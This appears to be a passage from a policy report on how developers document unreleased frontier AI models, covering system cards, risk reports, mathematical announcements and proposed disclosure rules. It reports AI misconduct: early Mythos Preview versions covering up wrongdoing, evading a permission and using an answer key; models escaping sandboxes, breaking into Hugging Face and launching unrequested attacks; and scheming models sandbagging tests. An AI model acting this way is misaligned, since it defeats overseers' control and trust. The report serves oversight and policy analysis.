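| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No; January 2027 | As California, plus registration | Public report at deployment; confidential summaries to the state | As California, if the model has a link to New York | No |
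| EU AI Act | No; August 2025 | Placing on the market; computation threshold for notice | Documentation and notice to EU authorities | Unclear; depends on recital 97 | No |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Published, but the act's duties had not begun | Placing on the market; serious incidents | Model Report and incident reports to the AI Office | Only if the act covers the model | No, unless the act covers it and a summary is needed to address risk |
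| White House accord (2026) | No; September 2026, voluntary | Agreement with assessors | Access for assessors, who publish reports | Only if selected | Only if selected |

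## How developers have documented models they did not release

In 2026, developers published information about several models they had not released, though the rules seldom required it. These publications ranged from a full system card to a large collection of mathematical proofs with no safety tests. Outsiders learned far more about some of these models than about others, and they learned it sooner.

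### The card for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of about 245 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, its first card for a model it had decided not to offer to the general public. In Anthropic's tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

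The card covers the same topics as a card for a commercial product, including weapons, hacking, alignment and tests by outside groups, some of them government bodies. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. It called the model its best-aligned so far by nearly every measure, but warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. The card describes problematic actions by early internal versions and includes case studies on covering up wrongdoing, one involving a way around a permission and another involving access to the correct answer to a task. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

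Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before outsiders could read the card. The company had held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, its first such review, because it was worried that the model might damage internal systems. However, the card's later date allowed it to include problems that Anthropic says it found in its own safety processes after staff began using the model.

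Anthropic had to correct even this thorough document the day after publication, removing a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. It made a more important correction to a companion document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), three days after publishing it, clarifying that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The first version could have led readers to think the monitoring was better tested than it was.

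Partner organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so it was not wholly unreleased. If the model exceeded the computation threshold in California's SB 53, that access probably counted as deployment, and Anthropic had to publish a report anyway. The card is therefore weak evidence that a company will document a model nobody outside the company can use. It is better evidence that such documentation is feasible, because Anthropic judged that it could publish this much about its most capable model on the day of the announcement without revealing too much to rivals or attackers.

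### Model 2 in the August risk report

Unlike a system card, a risk report makes an argument about a danger and applies it to all the developer's relevant models, so it can include a model that has no card of its own. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) starts with what to expect given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, then turns to the alignment tests.

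On 14 August, the public first heard of an unreleased Anthropic model through a safety document. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the model, called "Model 2", was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. Anthropic had not previously announced what Model 2 could do.

According to Axios, Anthropic described a model it had no plans to release as a "noticeable improvement" over Mythos 5 on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier risk reports because its most concrete tests no longer measured gains in capability. If a model solves nearly every task in a test, a stronger model can score only slightly higher, so the test cannot measure how much stronger it is. In the same report, Anthropic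 raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Outsiders therefore learned that the model existed, that staff relied on it and that the company was having trouble measuring it. Axios mentions no test scores for Model 2, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate card. Outsiders could still see that Anthropic's risk rating had risen. In April it had called misalignment risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models, and four months later it no longer called the risk very low.

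Periodic reports delay disclosure. The August report covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web, so its information was a month old when it appeared. If staff start using a model the day after one report's cut-off, and the next report comes after the full six months that Anthropic's policy allows, with the same lag, the public first reads about the model seven months after staff began using it. According to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic must update its analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, so Model 2 would not have triggered an update.

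### Astra's ten results

OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from GPT-6 Astra on 1 August 2026 and published the system card 33 days later, on 3 September, when it began releasing the model. It had also announced o3 before publishing a system card, with a gap of nearly four months.

By mid-August, OpenAI had said it was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical hacking ability, Axios reports. The warning came before customers had the model, and anyone responsible for a computer network could act on it, but it did not include the test results behind it. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that Astra sometimes launched unrequested attacks came out on 28 September, 58 days after the mathematics results. If OpenAI had shelved Astra in August, as it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the card might never have appeared.

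### Navier–Stokes and the results of October

OpenAI's next results came from a stronger model that it had only just started to train. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that it does not, because a flow can develop a singularity (a point where some quantity, such as speed, grows without limit) in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model behind the proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which OpenAI had begun to release five days earlier.

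OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Work on the problem ran from 1 to 6 September, ending once the company had a version of the proof in the formal language Lean. OpenAI advertised the model eleven days into its training. That was too early for a full system card, but OpenAI could have published a dated paragraph listing the safety tests it had run and the systems the model could reach.

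The scale of the work also raises a safety question, because OpenAI does not appear to have said how it monitored its mathematical agents' messages or what the monitoring found. According to OpenAI's figures, which Willison reproduces, the agents solving Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the number of agents as 10,000, more than eight times as many as in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Nothing suggests that the mathematical agents misbehaved.

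On 21 September OpenAI said the same model had settled more than 100 long-standing open problems, and wrote in general terms about responsible development and deployment. One day earlier, an OpenAI model in training had gained limited internet access through the DNS fault. The mathematical model may also have been in training then, but no public statement found so far identifies the model involved, and it could well have been a different one.

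The main release followed on 6 October. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, includes no safety evaluation. OpenAI says only that it is working to "responsibly release the model".

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three more results that OpenAI claimed on 26 October. The first is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A set of points that contains a needle of length one pointing in every direction can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture, it can never have fewer dimensions than the space around it. Mathematicians had previously proved this only up to three dimensions.

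The second is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a basic problem in computer science. Given a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each involving at most three of them, the problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, there is some δ above zero for which no algorithm can always finish in about 2^(δn) steps. If the hypothesis is false, there are algorithms whose exponent is as small a fraction of n as anyone likes, though they might still be far too slow to use.

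The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. This is one part of another Millennium Prize Problem, which also requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI released the model's output on the first two problems but withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, so the delay was unrelated to the model's safety.

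No safety evaluation of the model behind the September results is publicly known, and OpenAI is not known to have linked any later release to that model. OpenAI has since published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, but without a statement connecting the two models, readers cannot tell whether the card's results apply to the September model.

### What the Advisory Group asked for

Mathematicians demanded documentation and got some of it. On 11 September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports their concern that AI companies were using open problems to measure their models. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. They and the company agreed to form an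 independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI).

AGMAI's nine members, who are unpaid, include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that they accepted no limits on what they could say in public beyond confidentiality. According to El Comercio, he also warned that it would be naive to think the companies would not try to use the group's words for publicity. El Comercio adds that the group does not advise on the pace of OpenAI's internal progress. Judging whether a model is safe enough for staff to keep using, for example, seems to be well outside its task.

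AGMAI consulted other mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's main release. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-assisted proof, the group recommends the usual preprint, peer review and talks. For proofs that nobody understands yet, it sets out what the company should provide.

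| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's announcement of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Name the model | "Internal frontier model", without a name |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Not mentioned |
| Publish at least a summary of the chain of thought for each result | Ten summaries |
| Give the time taken and the estimated cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours per result |
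| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Statistics on attempted problems; choice not mentioned |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what remains | Lean versions of many proofs, with more to come |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it explores alternatives |
| Fund work to understand the results | Workshops, conferences and special programmes promised |
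| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI says it is important to continue |

OpenAI disclosed much more than it had for the 2025 olympiad. The count of attempted problems is especially useful because it partly addresses Tao's objection about quiet withdrawal. However, OpenAI provided only ten reasoning summaries for 372 groups of results, less than 3% of what the group wanted.

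### Why mathematicians still objected

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release the next day. AHM (2026) said that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that releasing over 700 files at once showed power rather than scholarship. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring the Advisory Group's central request to stop testing such problems on models that outsiders cannot use.

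That accusation is fair, because the group made the request at the start of its recommendations and OpenAI declined it while citing the group's advice. But the association was unlikely to welcome any version of the release, since its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, according to the Indian Express. Better papers and more summaries would therefore not have settled the dispute.

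Other critics objected that the results were hard to understand. The Advisory Group had asked companies to have their models rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a readable introduction, and to search the literature for earlier versions of its ideas. Leading mathematicians who met at the Royal Society on 29 October still complained that the papers were almost impenetrable. Kevin Buzzard told them that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. The Advisory Group also feared a two-tier system in which companies with private models advance faster than everyone else in the field.

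The most bitter dispute was over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working towards Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. He alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledged that it began its effort after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with the pair. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model had independently solved an earlier step, on the related Euler equations, in a totally different way, though its full solution followed a method similar to theirs. Some critics also claimed that OpenAI had used unpublished work that mathematicians had entered into its products, which OpenAI strongly denied. A full record of prompts and dates would help settle this, which is one reason the Advisory Group's list is useful.

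All these demands were about whether a result is right, who deserves credit for it and whether people can understand it. The announcement of the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, lists similar concerns, including the reliability and attribution of automatically generated results. A company could satisfy every documentation recommendation in the table without testing whether its model could help with biological weapons.

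### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's models have also produced mathematics without safety documents, so the same test applies to Anthropic. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on. Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros govern how the primes are distributed.

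In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had made partial progress on a mathematics problem. Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi* reports that an employee told the model to really try to solve the problem. The model worked alone for about a day and a half, divided the task among 60 subagents and tried 650 ideas. It used 31 million output tokens, compared with the 130 billion that OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. It produced new bounds related to the zeros, but Anthropic did not expect the approach to lead to a proof.

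Alpöge announced a full proof on his personal website on Friday 20 November. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he had messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the previous Sunday to ask about making it public. ETV Bharat's account suggests that he then waited until after the company's stock-market launch on Thursday. Anthropic declined to comment.

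The announcement did not specify which version of Claude was used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Its later article, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says it was an internal version. Anthropic has described several internal models in its safety documents, but no public statement found so far links any of them to the proof. The August risk report covered the period only to 15 July. The next report, due by mid-February 2027 on Anthropic's schedule, might include the model.

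On the day of the announcement, an outsider learned no more about the safety of this Claude model than about the safety of OpenAI's mathematical model, and OpenAI had at least disclosed when training began. Anthropic did not make the announcement itself. But the employee who did used its unreleased model, consulted its chief executive and gave the company publicity in the week of its IPO, so a disclosure rule would have to cover announcements like his.

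### What a verified proof establishes

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. They had verified four things:

- Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, as experts had already confirmed.
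- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, which dozens of people reproduced.
- The theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Every step of the proof is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others.

The third check guards against a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The fourth relies on a small program called the kernel, which tests each step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

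OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not go through these checks, and a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that its Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The argument in the paper may therefore be one that no computer has checked.

The mathematical claims have reached very different stages of verification.

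| Claim | Verification status |
|---|---|
| Astra's ten results, 1 August | No independent check found |
| Anthropic's bounds on the zeta function, August | Checked by Anthropic's own mathematicians and in Lean |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 September | Lean proof published; Hansen considers it a solution, but it differs from the paper; no prize awarded |
| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | Many have Lean proofs, others do not; no overall independent verdict found |
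| Kakeya conjecture, 26 October | Model's output released; no independent confirmation found |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October | Model's output released; no independent confirmation found |
| Yang–Mills existence, 26 October | OpenAI says it has a Lean proof; withheld when announced, so outsiders could not check it |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof; prize undecided |
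| Generalised Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Claimed by Alpöge; the certification covers only the classical version |

The Clay Institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. Its president has said the rules date from a "pre-AI era". According to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof.

None of this checking covers how a model behaved while it worked. A Lean checker only tests the steps in the file it receives. If one model wrote a proof inside its sandbox, and another broke into a server to get more computing power and then wrote the identical proof, the checker would return the same verdict for both. The verdict therefore should not change the reader's estimate of how likely it is that the model misbehaved. In a real case, the Erdős model produced a correct proof and also escaped its sandbox.

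The checks can catch attempts to cheat the checker. A model rewarded in training for passing Lean's tests might learn to alter the theorem or exploit a bug in the kernel. The comparison tools and independent checkers make it very unlikely that this happened with the Riemann proof, but they could not detect other misconduct, such as an intrusion or a breach of instructions.

Some of the records the Advisory Group requested would be more useful to safety researchers. Figures for time and computation show the conditions under which a model reached its result, and a chain of thought can show that the model looked for someone else's solution or tried to get around a restriction. But a company can leave such episodes out of a summary, and OpenAI published summaries for only ten results. To find out whether OpenAI's agents had exceeded their limits, an outsider would need the full logs of their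 actions or an independent examiner who had seen them.

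## Proposed disclosure rules applied to the 2025 models

A disclosure rule for unreleased models has to specify which event triggers the requirement, what the developer must report, how soon, to whom, and who verifies the report. Existing laws mostly use release as the trigger, so they would have produced no public document about OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model. Since 2024, researchers and company leaders have proposed other combinations, and governments have adopted few of them.

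### Choosing the trigger

A public capability announcement is the easiest trigger for a regulator to enforce, because everyone can see it. A rule with this trigger would have covered all four contest announcements of 2025, but it would miss every model whose capabilities a developer doesn't announce, and it would give developers a reason not to announce them. No prominent proposal seems to use this trigger, probably because most authors have worried more about secret models than advertised ones.

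In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed that internal deployment should trigger a system card, a rule that covers the models that can do most on a company's own systems. They would also have experts test each model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend, before staff start to use it. They single out this test because a scheming model could deliberately do badly on a weapons test, which would make that result worthless. The trigger misses models that are still under evaluation, as OpenAI's were when they broke into Hugging Face. It also lets the company decide when testing ends and use begins.

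A capability trigger applies when a model reaches a certain level of capability, whatever the developer does with the model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed one in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but agreed that the public should know what companies are building. Under their proposal, a developer would tell the public when it first observes a "novel and major capability", as measured by its own safety plan. It would disclose only that it had reached the capability, not how.

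This proposal would probably have led to no disclosure about the olympiad model. OpenAI's safety plan set thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and winning a gold medal in mathematics doesn't show that a model meets any of them. The model may well have been at the High level in biology, but OpenAI had already announced that level for ChatGPT agent two days before the medal, so reaching it was no longer new. A capability trigger also works only if the developer has run the relevant test.

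Under the fourth option, a developer would have to provide a document within a fixed number of days after it began or finished training a model, even if nobody used the model or heard about it. OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August 2026. With a limit of 30 days from the start of training, the document would have been due on 27 September, before the company published its 722 manuscripts. But the rule would also cover dozens of discarded experiments unless it applied only to large training runs. Counting from the end of training is harder because developers often keep adjusting a model for months.

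*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A regulator could then ask OpenAI about its olympiad model without first establishing that the company had "deployed" it. The law would still need an event or a schedule to determine when a report was due.

### Pachocki's perplexity measure

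Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a capability measure that developers can take early in a model's life. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, appeared on 22 November 2026. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text kept out of its training data. If the model gave probability p₁ to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the second and so on up to N tokens, then

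log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Pachocki published figures for several OpenAI models, measured on the company's internal code. Microsoft then reported a figure for one of its own models on the same test. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures, assuming those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

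| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Next range of concern | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

According to Pachocki, the unnamed model "started producing groundbreaking results" when OpenAI gave it open problems in mathematics. Nobody had known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in that range, how to attack their safety cases and what to make public, all "by the time they are first used". That deadline falls before release and is close to a rule triggered by internal deployment. He also proposes common limits that no developer would cross until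 it could monitor AI behaviour better, for example with a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

The essay calls for a rule more than it sets one out. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he did not set an initial limit or a date.

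Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Pachocki concedes. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text. One divides the text into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while the other divides it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.0. Multiplying tokens by log-perplexity gives 200 for both, so they predict the text equally well, though the first model's score looks better. Dividing that total by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, recommending a measure of this kind. Microsoft didn't need one for its own comparison because it divides text as OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test.

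The larger problem for the 2025 models is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI built its olympiad model in that period and credited the result to reinforcement learning and test-time compute. A perplexity limit would not have covered that model unless its base model was unusually strong.

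The figures are still a disclosure about unreleased models. Pachocki wrote that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Other companies may find it harder to publish similar figures. thezvi notes that Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December after its stock-market launch, and that publishing a new measure of its models during that period could expose it to lawsuits. A mandatory rule might help, because the company would no longer be choosing to publish.

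### Content and deadline

The shortest disclosure would be a single fact, as in Ball and Kokotajlo's capability notice. The longest would be a safety case, which Ball and Kokotajlo also propose. The developer would publish it with sensitive passages removed, so that outside scientists could find mistakes in the argument, and would not need a regulator's approval. With a single fact, people would learn about the danger but not what the company is doing about it, while a safety case takes a long time to write.

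Some proposals keep the familiar system card. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* summarises a framework from July 2025, the month of the olympiad, that would require a card when a company deploys a new model or adds "a substantial and new capability to an existing model". The second condition would arguably cover Google's gold-medal version of Gemini, since Gemini 2.5 already existed. Neither condition would cover OpenAI's experimental model, which was new but not deployed.

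Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers on 28 August 2025, less than six weeks after the medal, opens with OpenAI's decision to hold the olympiad model back for months. It calls for the US government to require more transparency about companies' most capable internal systems, how staff use them and how the companies secure them. It also proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models before deployment, begin its voluntary tests earlier in development.

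Acharya and Delaney emphasise security because they are concerned about theft. A rival that steals a model during internal testing gets it months earlier than one that waits for release. They describe a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level 1 deters hobby hackers and level 5 withstands the world's most capable attackers. Google had said its security for Gemini 2.5 was aligned with level 2. A developer could report its level in one line without describing its defences. Acharya and Delaney don't say how often companies should report or which models count as the most capable, so a legislator would have to decide both.

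A deadline determines whether readers get the safety information while they are still paying attention to the achievement. OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024. Under a 60-day deadline, its card would have been due on 18 February 2025, eight weeks before OpenAI published it. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which followed the announcement of its mathematical results by 33 days, would have met the deadline. But few people who read about a gold medal in July will look for a card in September, so a very short document could be due with the announcement itself.

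The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, written for a possible agreement between the United States and China, considers who should know about experiments and training runs while they are under way, and how long everyone else should wait. The same approach, with a separate delay for each recipient, would suit a disclosure rule within one country. A government agency could receive test results immediately, and the public could receive a summary after the developer had fixed any weakness that the results revealed.

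### Who receives the information and who checks it

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass consider reporting to government, other companies and civil society. The choice of recipient affects how much a developer can safely disclose. A developer can give a government agency details of an unfixed weakness, and the agency may be able to act on them, but the public then has to trust that it does. Under the proposal by Stix and colleagues, government agencies could veto some decisions about internal use when the stakes are high. In exchange, the developer might get help with energy supply or protecting its data centres.

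Ball and Kokotajlo want the public to know because people cannot deliberate about AI policy without knowing what is being built. They suggest that a government institute could publish the notice without naming the developer, which would reduce the commercial cost. However, only a few companies could be responsible, and journalists would soon start guessing which one. Anonymity would make no sense for a model that has been advertised, since readers need to connect the safety information with the model they have read about.

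Without verification, a disclosure rule relies on developers to report their own failures. Kwon and Casper find no provision for independent verification in either California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and see monitoring data in real time. Whistleblower protections, which Ball and Kokotajlo included in their proposal, are another check and cost less than on-site inspectors. California now protects some AI company employees who report problems, but according to Kwon and Casper, New York's act does not.

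In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, the nearest thing in AI to resident inspectors. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei's other two steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments worldwide. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic adopted the evaluator step on its own.

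In support of placing an evaluator inside the company, Amodei acknowledged that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Such an evaluator could see what Anthropic left out.

Embedded evaluators still need permission to disclose what they have seen. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), written by someone who had spent months negotiating a public account of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, criticizes the requirement that evaluators such as METR justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. OpenAI's first arrangement also gives Apollo Research's team only four months of access rather than permanent access. If such a team had worked at OpenAI in July 2025, it could have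 found out whether staff were using the olympiad model and how it had been tested. The public would have had to wait for the team's report, which might have omitted this information.

Amodei had called for stronger powers in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal for mandatory outside tests in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared the tests to inspecting aircraft before they ship. If the tests likewise took place at release, a company that used its strongest model only internally might never face one.

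### Three rules on 19 July 2025

The choices above combine into many possible rules. Three of them show the main differences when applied to OpenAI's olympiad model on the day of the announcement:

- a short public notice with any capability announcement
- a confidential report to a government at internal deployment
- a full public card, due only at release.

The table assumes that each rule was in force and that OpenAI obeyed it.

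| Rule | What the public would have had that day | What a government would have had | What the public would still not have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | About a page on the model's origins, uses, access, tests and incidents | The same page | Detailed test results, whether the page was accurate, and any problem OpenAI had not found |
| Confidential report | Nothing | A risk report if staff already used the model for practical work, otherwise nothing | All of the above, and whether a report existed |
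| Full card at release | Nothing | Nothing | All of the above, and which later card would cover the model |

Readers would have learned from the short notice whether staff used the model for daily work and whether anyone had tested whether it could help with biological weapons. Both are still unknown more than a year later. Even the entry "no dangerous-capability tests completed" would have been informative, though it would not have shown how dangerous the model was.

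The confidential report could have contained much more, but OpenAI might never have had to file one. If three researchers used the model only to write proofs, OpenAI could reasonably have said that it was not internally deployed. If other staff were using it to write code, a government agency would have received a report, perhaps weeks before the medal. The public could not have known which was the case. A small change to the rule would help the public tell, by having the developer publish the date it filed a report but not the report itself.

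Under the release rule, readers would have waited months for a card and still couldn't have matched it to the medal, because OpenAI does not seem to have linked the olympiad model to any release. The rule may also cover fewer models in future. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, more models would go unreleased, and the rule would not require cards for them.

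The release rule would have worked better in Google's case. The company gave selected mathematicians access to its gold-medal version of Gemini on 1 August. If limited access counted as release, Google would have had to publish a card for that version eleven days after announcing it. If the rule exempted access for evaluation, as California's law does, Google could have argued that it didn't have to publish one.

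A notice rule would have applied again on 17 September, when both companies announced their programming results. OpenAI would have had to say whether its experimental model was the one from July and whether anything had changed in the 60 days between. It would also have had to describe how that model and GPT-5 worked together.

### A short notice, field by field

The following notice illustrates what OpenAI could have posted alongside its olympiad result. The first entry draws on public statements by the company's researchers. The other entries are invented and do not describe the real model.

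| Field | Illustrative entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to released models | Experimental reasoning model. Shares a reinforcement learning system with ChatGPT agent but has a newer base model. Not a version of GPT-5. | Public statements |
| Current uses | Mathematical research and evaluation. Not used for coding or other company work. | Invented |
| Who has access | Twelve research staff. Nobody outside the company. No tools or internet access. | Invented |
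| Tests completed | Biology questions, on the version of 10 July, with up to one hour of computation per question. | Invented |
| Tests not completed | Cyberattacks, AI research and alignment. No outside testing. | Invented |
| Known incidents | None found. Automated monitoring covered all sessions since 1 June. | Invented |
| Next update | 17 October 2025, or within seven days of wider access or a serious incident. | Invented |

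The first field lets readers find the most relevant existing card and would let them trace the model later if OpenAI kept the entry up to date. The fields on use and access belong together because a model that twelve people use for proofs presents different risks from one that writes the company's monitoring software, even if the two are equally capable. A developer that gave its model tools after the contest would have to say so in these fields.

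The entry on completed tests includes the model version and the amount of computation used because both can change the result. It does not rate overall risk. A developer could add results as they became available. A separate field for missing tests is harder for a developer to ignore than a gap in a long report. If the cyberattack tests appeared in neither field, the notice would be visibly incomplete.

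The answer in the incident field depends on whose knowledge counts. The people who announced the Erdős result may not have heard that the model had already escaped its sandbox, and a rule that covered only what they knew would have let them write "none". A better rule would require the company to ask the teams that run and monitor the model before publishing. The field should also state how much of the model's activity the company monitored, since an unmonitored model will have no known incidents.

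The next update might be due, for example, 90 days after the announcement, the interval Charnock and colleagues proposed for reports on internal models. Updates would end when the developer published a full card for the model or stated that it had stopped using the model and did not plan to resume.

### Harder cases

A narrow mathematics system would need only a three-line notice. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind could have written that the system produced only formal proofs and that biological and cyberattack tests were therefore not applicable. Whether a test applies should depend on what a system can output and access, not on what its developer trained it for, so the developer of a language model should not be able to omit the biology entry by calling it a mathematics model. Requiring a short notice from narrow systems is safer than exempting them, because an exemption would let developers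 decide which systems are narrow.

Most of the test fields would be empty for a model still in training. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof eleven days into the model's training. It could still have named the snapshot, stated what its mathematical agents could access and described how it monitored their messages, because none of this required the training to be finished.

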